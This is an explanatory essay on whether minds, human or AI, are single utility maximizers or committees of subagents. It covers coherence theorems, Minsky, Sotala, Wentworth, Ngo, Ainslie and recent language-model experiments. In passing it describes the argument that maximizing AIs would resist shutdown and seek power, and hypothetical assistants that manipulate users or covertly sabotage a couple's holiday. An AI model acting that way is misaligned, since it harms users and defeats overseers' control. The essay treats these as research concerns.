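# Minsky, Ainslie and Dennett in the AI alignment debate about subagents

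## The question of whether a mind is one agent or many

Most everyday explanations of behaviour treat a person as one agent who acts on beliefs to reach goals. Economists and AI theorists have expressed that picture in mathematics. An equally familiar picture is that a mind consists of several parts with different aims, and that a person's behaviour results from how those parts interact. People describe themselves this way when they say that part of them wants to finish the essay and part of them wants to go to bed. Writers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites that host much of the informal theory of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), disagree about which picture fits humans better and which will fit advanced AI. LessWrong posts tagged *Subagents* date back to October 2008.

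### Utility and coherence

A utility maximizer is an agent whose choices an observer can describe as maximizing the expected value of a single function over outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) gives an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Suppose an agent values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. Someone offers to trade its apple for a coin flip that gives it an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The gamble has an expected value of ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, which is more than the apple's value, so the maximizer accepts. The agent need not have these numbers in its head. A hospital administrator who saves as many lives as a fixed budget allows will behave roughly as though every life had the same price, even if he finds the idea of pricing lives abhorrent.

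Yudkowsky's simplest illustration of why anything should behave this way is a person who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. That person will pay a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then swap pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, ending with the original pizza and one penny less. Forum writers call a family of results that supposedly generalize this example "coherence theorems". According to these results, either an agent's choices fit some utility function, or the agent wastes resources by following a strategy when a strictly better one was available. An agent is coherent in this sense if its choices fit together, so that it does not knowingly pass up a better way of reaching its goals.

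In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, examined the theorems usually cited for the claim that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to waste resources, and found that none establishes it. In the best known, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences fit an expected-utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms, but the theorem doesn't show that violating the axioms leads to waste. One of the axioms, completeness, requires that between any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley's counterexample is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, and still prefer neither when the egg comes with an extra dollar. If they were exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. Their preferences are therefore incomplete,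 and it is far from obvious that incomplete preferences lead to losses the way circular ones do.

### Subagents and the homunculus regress

Kaj Sotala, who wrote the Alignment Forum's wiki entry on subagents, defines the idea as a mind with many components that act independently and may each have their own goals and beliefs, rather than a mind with a single set of goals and beliefs. He adds that, despite the name, a subagent may be quite passive, such as one of several sets of beliefs that the same system consults one at a time.

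The caveat helps avoid what philosophers call the homunculus regress (from the Latin for "little man"), in which an explanation accounts for a mind by placing another full mind inside it. Suppose someone explains sight by saying that the eye forms an image and something in the brain looks at it. They must then explain how that inner viewer sees, and adding a second viewer inside the first only repeats the problem. Theories of inner agents always risk the same regress. If a lazy part of a person outvoted a diligent part, and the lazy part believes, plans and gives in to temptation just as a whole person does, there are now two minds to explain instead of one. The regress stops only if the parts are simpler than the whole, and a set of beliefs that does nothing until something consults it is much simpler.

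### What alignment researchers have at stake

An AI that learns what a person wants may be learning from someone who is internally divided. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) use a toy model of a human made up of a set of parts with different motivations, a shared model of the world, and a mechanism that turns what the parts want into action. "What the human wants" could then mean the mechanism's output, what the individual parts want, or what a better mechanism would have produced.

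These two readings soon lead to different behaviour. An assistant that serves the mechanism's output, asked to make its user more productive, might weaken the user's interest in friends, family and sport. An assistant that serves the parts directly, asked to book a holiday for a couple, could simulate years of the user's private deliberation, conclude that the user would on reflection rather leave the partner, and book a terrible holiday to hasten the breakup. Kulveit and Hadshar think that existing alignment proposals mostly assume one of these readings implicitly, and that researchers cannot leave the choice to a later, cleverer AI.

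It also matters whether the AI itself is one agent or many. Thornley attacks the standard argument that sufficiently advanced AIs will not follow strategies that are worse by their own lights, so they will look like expected-utility maximizers, and that maximizers of most goals would seek power and resist being switched off. That argument needs at least some revision if an advanced AI is a loose assembly of parts. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* takes a middle position, on which agents have a general incentive to become more coherent, but the incentive may be so weak that it often makes no difference.

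Experiments on language models have so far produced evidence for both views. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), made models choose between pairs of outcomes and found that a fitted utility function accounted for the choices better in larger models. In the largest models, violations of transitivity (the circular pattern in the pizza example) occurred less than 1% of the time. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took a subset of the same outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. They then tested 100 of these sets against 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so the win rate should never fall as the version improves. On average across 16 model configurations, it never fell in 59.5% of cases, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, reached 80.1%.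 Reasoning raised the score at every size of GPT-5.4, but larger models did not consistently score higher. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1% and the full-size model 41.3%.

The test is strict because one small dip makes a whole seven-step curve fail. When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. So they clearly respond to what makes an outcome better, but their responses don't form a single ranking.

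In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models many times on the same tasks and split the errors into a consistent part and an inconsistent part. The inconsistent share grew as the models reasoned or acted for longer, and the researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But an agent with one fixed goal and unreliable judgment would also go wrong in a different way each time, so this is weaker evidence against the single-agent picture than it may seem.

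### Human agency as a leaky abstraction

One route to the subagent view is through psychology. In his *Sequence introduction* (January 2019), which opens a long series of posts on multiagent models of mind, Sotala calls human agency a "leaky abstraction", a programmers' term for a simplification that lets people ignore how a system works until the system does something the simplification didn't predict. Sotala thinks that treating people as agents with goals usually works, but that when it fails, one has to understand the underlying workings of the mind.

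Sotala's main example of a leak in the single-agent picture is akrasia, acting against one's own better judgment, as in procrastination. If the mind is a single agent, the fault has to lie somewhere in its reasoning, and cognitive biases are the obvious explanation. Sotala considers this view the biggest flaw of the "Sequences", the Yudkowsky essays around which LessWrong grew, because learning about biases does not seem to have made people much more effective. He offers this as an impression in hindsight, without data. In his own picture, akrasia is disagreement among subagents about what to do. A person manages to change a habit when the mind as a whole gives high probability to the new behaviour being better, no heavily weighted subagent blocks it, and the person has enough slack in their life to try it out. To explain how this works, he draws on meditation, on Internal Family Systems,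 a school of psychotherapy that works with a person's "parts", and on the global workspace, a theory of how brain processes share information.

A subagent that can block a change has, in effect, a veto. Seven months later the same device turned up in a mathematical argument.

### A committee in which everyone has a veto

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (August 2019) starts with an agent whose preferences are incomplete. The agent prefers pizza with any topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. Between pepperoni alone and mushroom alone, it keeps whichever it already has.

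Suppose a committee of two is choosing a pizza. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushroom, and the committee accepts a change only if it leaves neither worse off. Score each pizza by whether it satisfies the first member and the second: plain is (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1), and both (1, 1). Starting from plain, the committee accepts either topping. It refuses to trade pepperoni for mushroom because the first score would drop from 1 to 0, and it refuses the reverse trade because the second score would drop. It accepts an offer of both toppings whichever pizza it has. No series of trades can lead the committee in a circle and leave it worse off, since each trade it accepts leaves both members at least as well off as before.

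For any finite set of options and any preferences without cycles, some committee of this kind reproduces the preferences exactly. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension, which is two for the pizzas. Wentworth's favourite real example is a financial market. Markets are hard to exploit, but in general no single utility function describes one, because a market's behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and that depends on what happened earlier. The traders will never vote to redistribute their wealth, so the market "prefers" whatever distribution it already has.

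Human choices also look path-dependent, so Wentworth suggests that people approximate a committee of utility maximizers. If an AI could one day calculate preferences from a complete map of a brain's connections, he would bet that it would find several negotiating optimizers rather than one.

The bet goes well beyond what the theorem proves, because a committee that reproduces someone's choices on paper may correspond to nothing in their brain, just as the hospital administrator may never think of a price. The pizza example is also weaker than it looks. A single function that gives plain cheese 0, each single topping 1 and the combination 2 yields the same choices, provided the agent stays put when scores tie. A small improvement, like Thornley's extra dollar, distinguishes the committee from this agent. If the committee is offered a slightly better pepperoni pizza for its mushroom one, the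 mushroom member still vetoes the trade, whereas an agent that was merely indifferent would accept it.

### The contract that completes the preferences

Four years later Wentworth withdrew the claim that such a committee does nothing wrong. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, had convinced him that a committee with gaps in its preferences misses gains it could have had. Wentworth and David Lorell work through the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), using themselves as the committee's members and a longer list of options.

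| Pizza | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David get a few chances to swap their pizza for a randomly chosen one, and either can veto a swap. If they have mushroom, they turn down anchovy because John objects, and if they have anchovy, they turn down pepperoni because David objects. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. No single utility function fits these choices, even if it allows ties, because tying mushroom with anchovy and anchovy with pepperoni would also tie mushroom with pepperoni.

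So before any offers arrive, they sign a contract. John gives up his veto on going from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on going from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they now have one complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

Whether both gain depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose, with invented figures, that the contract moves them from mushroom to anchovy 10% of the time and from anchovy to pepperoni 30% of the time. John gains 0.5 on average and David loses 0.1, so David won't sign. They can fix this by randomizing, with a draw at the signing that binds David to his promise with probability one third. Each move then happens 10% of the time. Anchovy is as common as before, mushroom is 10 percentage points less likely, pepperoni is 10 points more likely, and each man gains 0.1 on average.

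Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a bargain exists whenever a system prefers B to A and has no preference between some third option C and either of them. If there is no such trio, the preferences already fit a utility function. A committee whose members can make binding agreements therefore has a reason to keep bargaining until it becomes a single utility maximizer.

They present this as a sketch and acknowledge its weaknesses. The members must share the same beliefs about which offers are coming, and they are oddly short-sighted when they trade, given that they were far-sighted enough to sign a contract. Their model also treats a missing preference as a veto, because the system moves only when it prefers to move. Thornley instead lets an agent choose either option when it has no preference between them, provided it never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down.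 Such an agent could go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni without a contract. How far the 2023 argument applies to a single mind thus depends on whether that mind's missing preferences act as vetoes.

Wentworth and Lorell wrote their reply after Thornley, in a contest entry, proposed using incomplete preferences for safety. He developed the idea in *The shutdown problem* (2024), arguing that AI agents trained to have the right kind of gaps in their preferences could stay useful without acquiring a motive to resist shutdown. If agents tend to close their own gaps, that protection may not last.

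When the argument is applied to humans, the doubtful step is the assumption that subagents can make binding contracts. John and David can hold each other to a contract, but it is much less clear what would hold one part of a person to a promise made to another part.

### Three older accounts

The forum writers often refer to three earlier thinkers who described the mind as divided. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that intelligence arises from many simple processes, none of which has a mind of its own. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Breakdown of Will* (2001), described a person as a succession of interests that bargain with one another across time, because people give more weight to near rewards than to distant ones. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), proposed the multiple drafts model, in which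 the brain revises many versions of events in parallel and no inner viewer watches a finished one.

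## Minsky's Society of Mind

In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky tries to explain how intelligence can arise from parts that have none. In the late 1960s, he and Seymour Papert, a colleague at MIT, built a robot with a camera and a mechanical hand that copied structures made of children's blocks. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, traces the theory to that project, in which no single method worked well on its own. For example, the robot could rarely make out an object's shape from the camera image alone, so it also needed knowledge about which objects it was likely to encounter.

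Chess programs of the time couldn't recognize printed letters, programs that recognized letters couldn't prove theorems, and nobody had a good idea of how to join them. Minsky explains in Edge's *Smart Machines* that he wrote the book to work out how to get such different programs to cooperate.

### Builder and its parts

Minsky's main example is a child building a tower. He supposes that the child's mind contains a process called Builder, which switches on three others: Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts a block on it, and End decides whether it is high enough. Add in turn switches on Find, Get and Put. Get has to move the hand and grasp the block that Find has located, and Put has to move the hand again and let go. The chain continues down to processes that only move muscles.

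Minsky calls a single process of this kind an agent, and a group of agents that together perform a task an agency. Builder is both. Someone who watched it from outside, together with everything it sets off, would think it knew how to build towers, but Builder itself contains only a few switches and no knowledge of towers. The skill depends on how the agents are connected, and a list of them wouldn't show which one turns on which.

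Minsky answers the homunculus regress by requiring that no agent be intelligent itself. The theorist must check this at every step and replace any agent that has to do something complicated with a group of simpler ones. Otherwise the theory would resemble the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that, as Edgar Allan Poe revealed, had a man hidden inside.

Minsky's rule is a good way to stop the regress, but it explains the mind only as far as someone has carried it out, and his explanation is unfinished. Find is less simple than it looks, because it must avoid picking a block that is already holding up the tower. To do that, it has to interpret the scene in light of what the child is trying to build, and Minsky admits that this requires a theory of what understanding and goals are.

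### How a quarrel ends

Children also like to knock towers down. In *Conflict*, one of the book's short sections, Minsky adds an agent called Wrecker. Wrecker and Builder both work under Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. All three belong to Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. Wrecker and Builder can conflict when the tower is high enough for Wrecker but not for Builder.

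Under Minsky's "principle of non-compromise", the longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors. If Builder and Wrecker stay deadlocked, Play-with-Blocks weakens and the child may turn to the dolls. If the trouble continues, Play itself weakens, and Eat or Sleep takes over. The conflict then ends without any agent having decided how tall the tower should be. Wrecker may still succeed, because a single kick can knock the tower down once Play loses control.

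In Wentworth's pizza committee, a deadlock preserves whatever the committee already has, while in Minsky's society both sides lose control. This makes the child's choices hard to fit to a utility function. An equally tired child would keep playing if the game was going well but go to bed if Builder and Wrecker were stuck, so a description of its preference between play and sleep would have to include the state of their conflict. Singh describes the principle more generously, as a manager's cue to bring in a third agent from whose viewpoint the conflict disappears. In the book's wording, which MIT's *Glossary of Terms* reproduces, other agents take over and the quarrelling ones are "dismissed".

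Minsky writes that small agents know too little to negotiate, and he warns against any close analogy between them and the members of a human community. Instead, they switch each other on and off. A K-line, for example, is an agent that attaches itself to whichever agents were active when a person solved a problem, and later turns them on again. A censor interrupts the states of mind that usually come before a bad idea, according to *The Society of Mind*, a set of MIT course slides (Muco, 2015). Minsky thought that only large agencies might become versatile enough to make deals.

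### Professor Challenger

The passage that Sotala later quoted is about such large agencies. In it, Minsky describes trying to concentrate on a problem while getting sleepy. He imagined that a competitor, whom he calls Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. This made him angry enough to keep working for a while. Oddly, Challenger had never been interested in that kind of problem.

In Minsky's analysis, his agency for Work needed to stop Sleep but couldn't do so directly. Anger tends to counter Sleep, but the brain has no direct connection that lets Work switch on Anger. Instead, Work called up a memory of Challenger and an imagined defeat. This fantasy aroused Anger, which held off Sleep.

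Minsky thinks the brain lacks such a useful connection because "directness is too dangerous." If Work could turn off Sleep, people would soon wear out their bodies, and if it could turn on Anger, they would fight all the time. A species whose members could switch off hunger or pain would quickly die out. He concludes that evolution must have removed the direct connections, so agencies have to influence one another indirectly. He thinks self-control is so unreliable for the same reason. People who promise themselves a reward for finishing a task often break the bargain or demand a larger reward, much as they might when dealing with someone else.

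The explanation is appealing, but it rests on one remembered episode and a guess about evolution. Minsky complicates it a few pages later by saying that the wish to work and the annoyance with Challenger were probably so intermingled that neither came first. "Work", as he describes it here, is also suspiciously clever, since it finds the right memory and exploits it to reach a goal. By Minsky's own rule, Work should be explained in terms of simpler parts, as Builder was, but he doesn't do that in this passage.

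Singh, whose review is sympathetic, found that at least up to 2003 there had been "few attempts to implement very much of the theory", whereas one complaint is that attempts to program it failed. He blames the book's form, since Minsky scattered the mechanical details across it in fragments. Researchers did build some of the parts. Pattie Maes wrote a planning system directly inspired by the book, Robert Hearn built a programming language around K-lines, and the K-line idea led to a technique in which a program reuses its whole record of solving an earlier problem, including dead ends. The main obstacle was finding a way to describe a large agency that a programmer could then translate into simple agents, a step that is also missing from the account of Work.

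### Sotala's bids

In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (March 2019), Sotala reprints most of the Challenger passage under the heading "Interlude: Minsky on mutually bidding subagents". The idea of bidding comes from a neuroscience model that Sotala credits to Redgrave and McHaffie. In this model, many brain systems send "bids" for or against a course of action to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. Signals looping back from the basal ganglia inhibit the competing systems until one action is dominant enough to go ahead.

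Sotala imagines someone eating in a restaurant in Jurassic Park. The hunger system's bids are winning, which inhibits the threat system. When two velociraptors come in through the window, the threat system sends a much stronger bid. This inhibits the hunger system instead, and the diner jumps up and runs.

The bids also carry different weights. A bid's strength partly reflects the system's estimate of how likely an action is to be the best one, and the brain gives more weight to systems with more important concerns, such as survival. Weighting probabilities by importance is close to calculating expected utility. Sotala says that the process as a whole does this implicitly, so the mind he describes has many parts but behaves, on average, rather like a utility maximizer.

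The heaviest weights belong to protectors, a term from Internal Family Systems for subagents that keep a person out of situations that were once catastrophic. He gives the example of Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe. One protector makes Eric say yes to every request. This leaves him no time for himself as an adult, so another makes him avoid people who might ask for things. When that isn't enough, a third produces exhaustion and depression, which give him an acceptable excuse for not doing what he promised.

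The model treats the disagreement behind akrasia as a contest of bids. Sotala describes checking his phone when bored, although he believes that letting his mind wander gives him more ideas. Some of his subsystems favour letting his mind wander instead. Others have some reason to doubt the change, because the phone has often shown him something interesting and the benefits of a wandering mind are slower and less certain. A person can strengthen a new habit's position by vividly imagining its results, which may bring in other subsystems that care about those results. Minsky's fantasy about Challenger fits this account, because it brings Anger into the auction on the side of Work.

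Minsky contributes nothing beyond this fit, though. Sotala adds no commentary to the passage, and his argument doesn't depend on it. The post's LessWrong curator praised the interlude as entertaining and a nice change of pace, which seems about right.

If the weighted total favours the phone, then the system as a whole has judged the phone to be better, and it is unclear whether the person is acting against their better judgment. Sotala accepts this, saying that people fail to change because they don't, as whole systems, know that the change would be good. But then one can explain any failure to change by supposing that some subagent had enough weight. Testing the model would require measuring the bids before seeing what the person does.

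### Too simple or too human

Three months before Sotala's post, Jan Kulveit looked for a theory with parts of the right size and didn't find one. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (December 2018), he complains that the subpersonalities in psychologists' theories are almost fully human, and that explaining humans as a composition of humans is of little use for alignment. Minsky's agents have the opposite problem, since many are only about as complex as a single logic gate. Kulveit says he made only a "very shallow review" of the literature, and his criticism overlooks Minsky's agencies, which come at every level of complexity between a switch and a person. But the criticism is partly right, because Minsky doesn't precisely describe an agency like Work.

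Kulveit's own candidates are subprograms in a brain that constantly predicts its sensory inputs. Each tracks some variable, such as hunger or social status, and "predicts" a desirable level of it. A mismatch between prediction and reality creates pressure to act. He thinks a utility function may describe these subprograms better than it describes the whole person, because a person's actions result from a game among them.

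He illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better in any single round by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player and mutual betrayal 1, two subagents stuck betraying each other keep leaving the person with (1, 1) when (3, 3) was available. No weighted sum of the two subagents' utilities ranks (1, 1) highest. An observer could still invent a function that does, but it would represent something that no part of the person wants.

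Kulveit allows that people behave more like maximizers when one subagent is in charge, or when the subagents manage to bargain. A person may trade shares for money quite consistently but exchange money, free time and friendship at very different rates in different situations.

If he is right, an AI that learns people's values from their behaviour faces several traps:

- Someone torn between two options may do nothing, and the AI may take this for indifference.
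- An AI that asks questions can choose its wording so as to favour one subagent over another, and so obtain the answer it wants.
- An AI that listens only to the conscious, talking part of the mind may learn mostly what society approves of.
- Someone who strongly expects to fail may act so as to bring the failure about, which would look like wanting it.

One commenter agreed that inferring values is hard but was more optimistic about subagents. If a mind is a collection of agents that each have a utility function, the commenter wrote, "that's a win", because aligning an AI with them requires only a reasonable way of dividing utility fairly among them. The commenter assumes that somebody has already identified the subagents and worked out what each one wants. Kulveit lists inferring the players' goals from the game they play as an open research problem. The argument would also fail for the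 kind of mind Minsky describes, at least at the bottom level, because the agents there are like switches and have no utility to divide.

### Ngo's coalitions

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had recently left OpenAI, proposed in March 2025 that agents consist of subagents that compete and cooperate, which in turn consist of smaller subagents, and so on. He calls this coalitional agency and credits the broad idea to Minsky, describing it as the core premise of *The Society of Mind*.

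The credit to Minsky is generous, given how much his theory differs from Ngo's. Ngo wants a "scale-free" theory that applies equally to the parts of a person, whole people, companies and countries. His subagents are roughly consistent clusters of beliefs and goals, ranging from someone's attitudes to a single object up to an entire ideology. In Minsky's society, the lowest-level agents have no beliefs or goals. Minsky also warned against comparing the society of mind with human communities, a comparison that is central to Ngo's project.

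Ngo disputes the assumption that maximizers who join forces should become one larger maximizer. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under assumptions that look reasonable, the merged agent's utility must be a weighted average of its members' utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in direct proportion to how much they get, and there are ten cakes. With weights of 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, giving Alice everything scores 6, an even split scores 5, and giving Bob everything scores 4, so Alice gets all the cake. Reversing the weights gives it all to Bob. With equal weights, every division scores 5, and a tiny bribe could decide who gets what. They could toss a coin, but an expected-utility maximizer can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, and whoever lost would be tempted to back out.

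Ngo proposes that the subagents agree on an incentive-compatible procedure, meaning one that each participant does best by following. A familiar example is "I cut, you choose", where the person cutting makes the pieces equal because the other will take the larger one. He sketches a system for a whole mind, with a prediction market to settle beliefs, auctions to choose actions and votes to settle values. In the auction, a subagent pays what it bid for the right to carry out a plan and then collects the reward, so it loses by exaggerating how good the plan is. Sotala's bidders don't pay what they bid, although learning may later give them less weight.

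A commenter objected that the cake example understates the benefits of a maximizer. An agent with equal weights would give all the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply, and both parties could welcome that in advance. In an invented example, their budget buys 12 cakes for one of them or 10 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one. Splitting the budget gives each an average of 5.5 cakes, while merging gives each a 50% chance of 12, an average of 6. Another commenter generalized the point, arguing that two AIs should never accept a merger if a different one would be better for both, and that the mergers that pass this test are exactly the ones that produce a utility maximizer, sometimes after a coin flip to decide which.

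Ngo conceded the arithmetic and rewrote the section. He answered that the deal fails as soon as the bargaining is slightly less than ideal. Both parties have reason to lie about how hard it is to provide them with cake. Whoever learns that they will get none has reason to defect. A friend of Alice's could offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's resources to her. Ngo says standard theory treats these problems as messy details, but he takes them as hints that the theory is missing something.

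The critics are right about parties who can trust each other completely, but Ngo is right that most parties can't. It is an open question whether a single mind resembles parties who have that trust or parties who lack it. The contract between Wentworth's committee members raised the same question. Ngo himself calls the work vague and tentative.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) gave a more formal version in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent each subagent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, where a higher probability means a stronger preference. They combine subagents by taking a weighted product of their probabilities, and ask when every member prefers the combination to acting alone. Two subagents that differ can sometimes both gain, but only when there are three or more possible outcomes. For example, one might put 60% on pizza,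 almost 40% on curry and 0.01% on sushi, while the other has the same figures with curry and sushi swapped. With equal weights, the combination puts about 98% on pizza, because each subagent nearly rules out the other's second choice. Pizza is the first choice of both, so both prefer the combination. If the probabilities are averaged instead, no member can gain without another losing. The subagents in this model cannot lie or break promises, however, so the theorems don't address the problems that Ngo raised against his critics.

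### Societies inside language models

AI researchers have also applied Minsky's term "society of mind" to groups of language models. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), uses it for a method in which several models debate a question. The method reduced errors on math word problems and factual questions. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) also credits Minsky but notes that the agents are now "genuine reasoners rather than rule-following automata". That change discards Minsky's answer to the regress, because a debate among reasoners may explain why the group does well but can't explain how any of them reasons.

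In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a single model reasons like a society. They gave 8,262 problems to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which are trained to write out long chains of reasoning, and to ordinary chat models, including the closest relative of each. They used another language model to search the reasoning for signs of conversation. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to include a question followed by an answer, and 21 points more likely to include a shift in perspective.

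To test whether this affects accuracy, the researchers found a feature in the internal activity of a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that responds to conversational surprise, such as "Oh!". They amplified it while the model attempted 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy only to 23.8%, so the model had apparently not been relying on it much. Accuracy was only about 4 points higher when they amplified other, randomly chosen conversational features than when they amplified random non-conversational ones. This suggests that much of the gain came from this particular feature rather than from conversation in general.

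The training experiments are stronger evidence. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding it only for correct answers and proper formatting. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and it began to question and contradict itself without being rewarded for it. Before this stage, they also trained some copies on worked solutions written as dialogues and others on solutions written as monologues. After 40 steps, the dialogue version scored 38% and the monologue version 28%. With another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. A follow-up essay, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), stresses that nobody trained these models to produce societies of thought. But the models had learned from human writing, which is full of arguments and conversations they could imitate.

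Kim and colleagues mention Minsky once, as a precedent, but the "society" they describe is unlike his. Its members are voices with personalities, such as a sceptical checker and an inventive improviser, which makes them closer to the subpersonalities Kulveit found too human. It is also unclear whether these voices are separate. The researchers tested their judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and it estimated the number of speakers well, which shows that it can count people who really are distinct. But the judge might also count two people when a single author writes "wait, that can't be right", and Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the models contain a group or one mind imitating a group.

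## Ainslie's bargaining between present and future selves

Minsky's agents all exist at the same time, whereas Ainslie divides a person by time. The two sides of a conflict might be the person who sets an alarm at night and the person who hears it in the morning. He calls his theory picoeconomics, meaning the economics of something smaller than one person. It starts from a finding about how people and animals value delayed rewards.

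### Why preferences reverse

Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, use a formula from the psychologist James Mazur:

V = A / (1 + kD)

In the formula V = A / (1 + kD), V is what the reward is worth now, A is what it would be worth with no delay, D is the delay, and k reflects how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 0.2 per day, and someone can choose between a reward of 50 and a reward of 100 that comes ten days later. Thirty days before the smaller reward is available, it is worth 7.1 and the larger one 11.1, so they intend to wait. Five days before, both are worth 25, and after that they prefer the smaller reward. When the smaller reward is at hand, it is worth 50 and the larger one is worth 100 / (1 + 0.2 × 10) = 33.3, so they take the 50.

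This is hyperbolic discounting. Economists usually assume exponential discounting, in which each day of delay removes the same percentage of a reward's value, so preferences never reverse. At 10% a day, the two rewards are worth 50 and 34.9 when the smaller is available immediately, and 2.12 and 1.48 thirty days earlier. The smaller is worth 1.43 times as much on both dates because the ten extra days always shrink the larger by the same proportion. Under Mazur's formula, the ten extra days remove two thirds of the larger reward's value when the smaller is available immediately, but only about a fifth of it thirty days earlier.

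A hyperbolic discounter is therefore incoherent in much the same way as Yudkowsky's pizza customer. A month ahead, they would pay a penny to swap the 50 for the 100, and on the day they would pay another penny to swap back. Yet at every moment they choose the option with the highest discounted value, so they can be irrational without miscalculating anything.

Ainslie likes to demonstrate the effect on audiences. Dion Scott-Kakures's review of *Breakdown of Will* quotes Ainslie's report that more than half the people in a room usually prefer $100 now to $200 in three years, while almost everyone prefers $200 in nine years to $100 in six. Ainslie and Monterosso also cite an experiment by Kirby and Herrnstein in which more than 90% of participants switched from a smaller, earlier cash reward to a larger, later one as the delays to both increased.

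### The parties to the bargain

Ainslie calls the parties to this bargaining "interests". An interest consists of the mental processes that a person has learned because they lead to a particular reward. When two rewards compete at the same moment, the stronger one wins. Interests remain distinct only if they dominate at different times, because each can then use its turn in control to hinder the other.

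Ainslie's account avoids the homunculus regress without making the parts simple, which was Minsky's solution. The evening self is as clever as the morning self, but neither is inside the other, and no executive controls them both. However, Ainslie has to assume that people can plan and predict. He explains why they keep or abandon their plans, but not how they come up with them.

The simplest way to hinder a later interest is to take away its options. Ainslie showed in 1974 that pigeons can learn to do this. The birds got a small amount of food immediately if they pecked a key and a larger amount after a delay if they didn't, and most of them pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then gave them an earlier chance to peck a key of a different colour, which kept the tempting option from becoming available. Only three of the ten birds learned to peck this key consistently, and they didn't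 peck it when doing so had no such effect. Their behaviour is hard to explain if preferences stay fixed as a reward approaches.

### Bundling

People can also control themselves without removing any options, by treating one choice as settling a whole series of similar ones. Ainslie calls this bundling. Suppose the choice between 50 and 100 comes up six times, ten days apart, and the first 50 is available now. The discounted values add up to 93.9 for always taking the smaller reward and 95.5 for always waiting. With only five choices, the totals would be 89.4 and 87.8, so taking the smaller reward would have the higher value. Bundling works because hyperbolic curves flatten out, so the larger rewards further along the series still count for a lot. An exponential discounter gains nothing from it, since the ratio between the two discounted rewards is the same in every pair.

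But there is a third possibility, which is to take the 50 today and start waiting tomorrow. Today's self values the options as follows:

| | Later selves wait | Later selves take the smaller reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait today | 95.5 | 77.2 |
| Take 50 today | 112.2 | 93.9 |

Whatever the later selves do, today's self does better by taking the 50. Each later self will be in a similar position, although today's self would rather they all waited than all gave in. Ainslie therefore compares the relationship between successive selves to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The comparison is imperfect because a later self can't punish an earlier one. Instead, today's self expects its choice to set a precedent. If giving in today means that the later selves will probably give in too, the real choice is between 95.5 and 93.9.

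Ainslie and Monterosso illustrate this with a smoker who is trying to quit and craves a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now, refusing this cigarette is pointless. If the angel says she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette is harmless. She has a reason to refuse only if she doesn't know whether she will keep smoking and today's choice may affect it.

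This is how Ainslie explains what could hold one part of a person to a promise made to another, a question that Wentworth and Lorell's contract left open. Breaking the promise damages the person's own expectation of getting the larger rewards, which gives them a reason to keep it without outside enforcement. Ainslie calls this relationship intertemporal bargaining.

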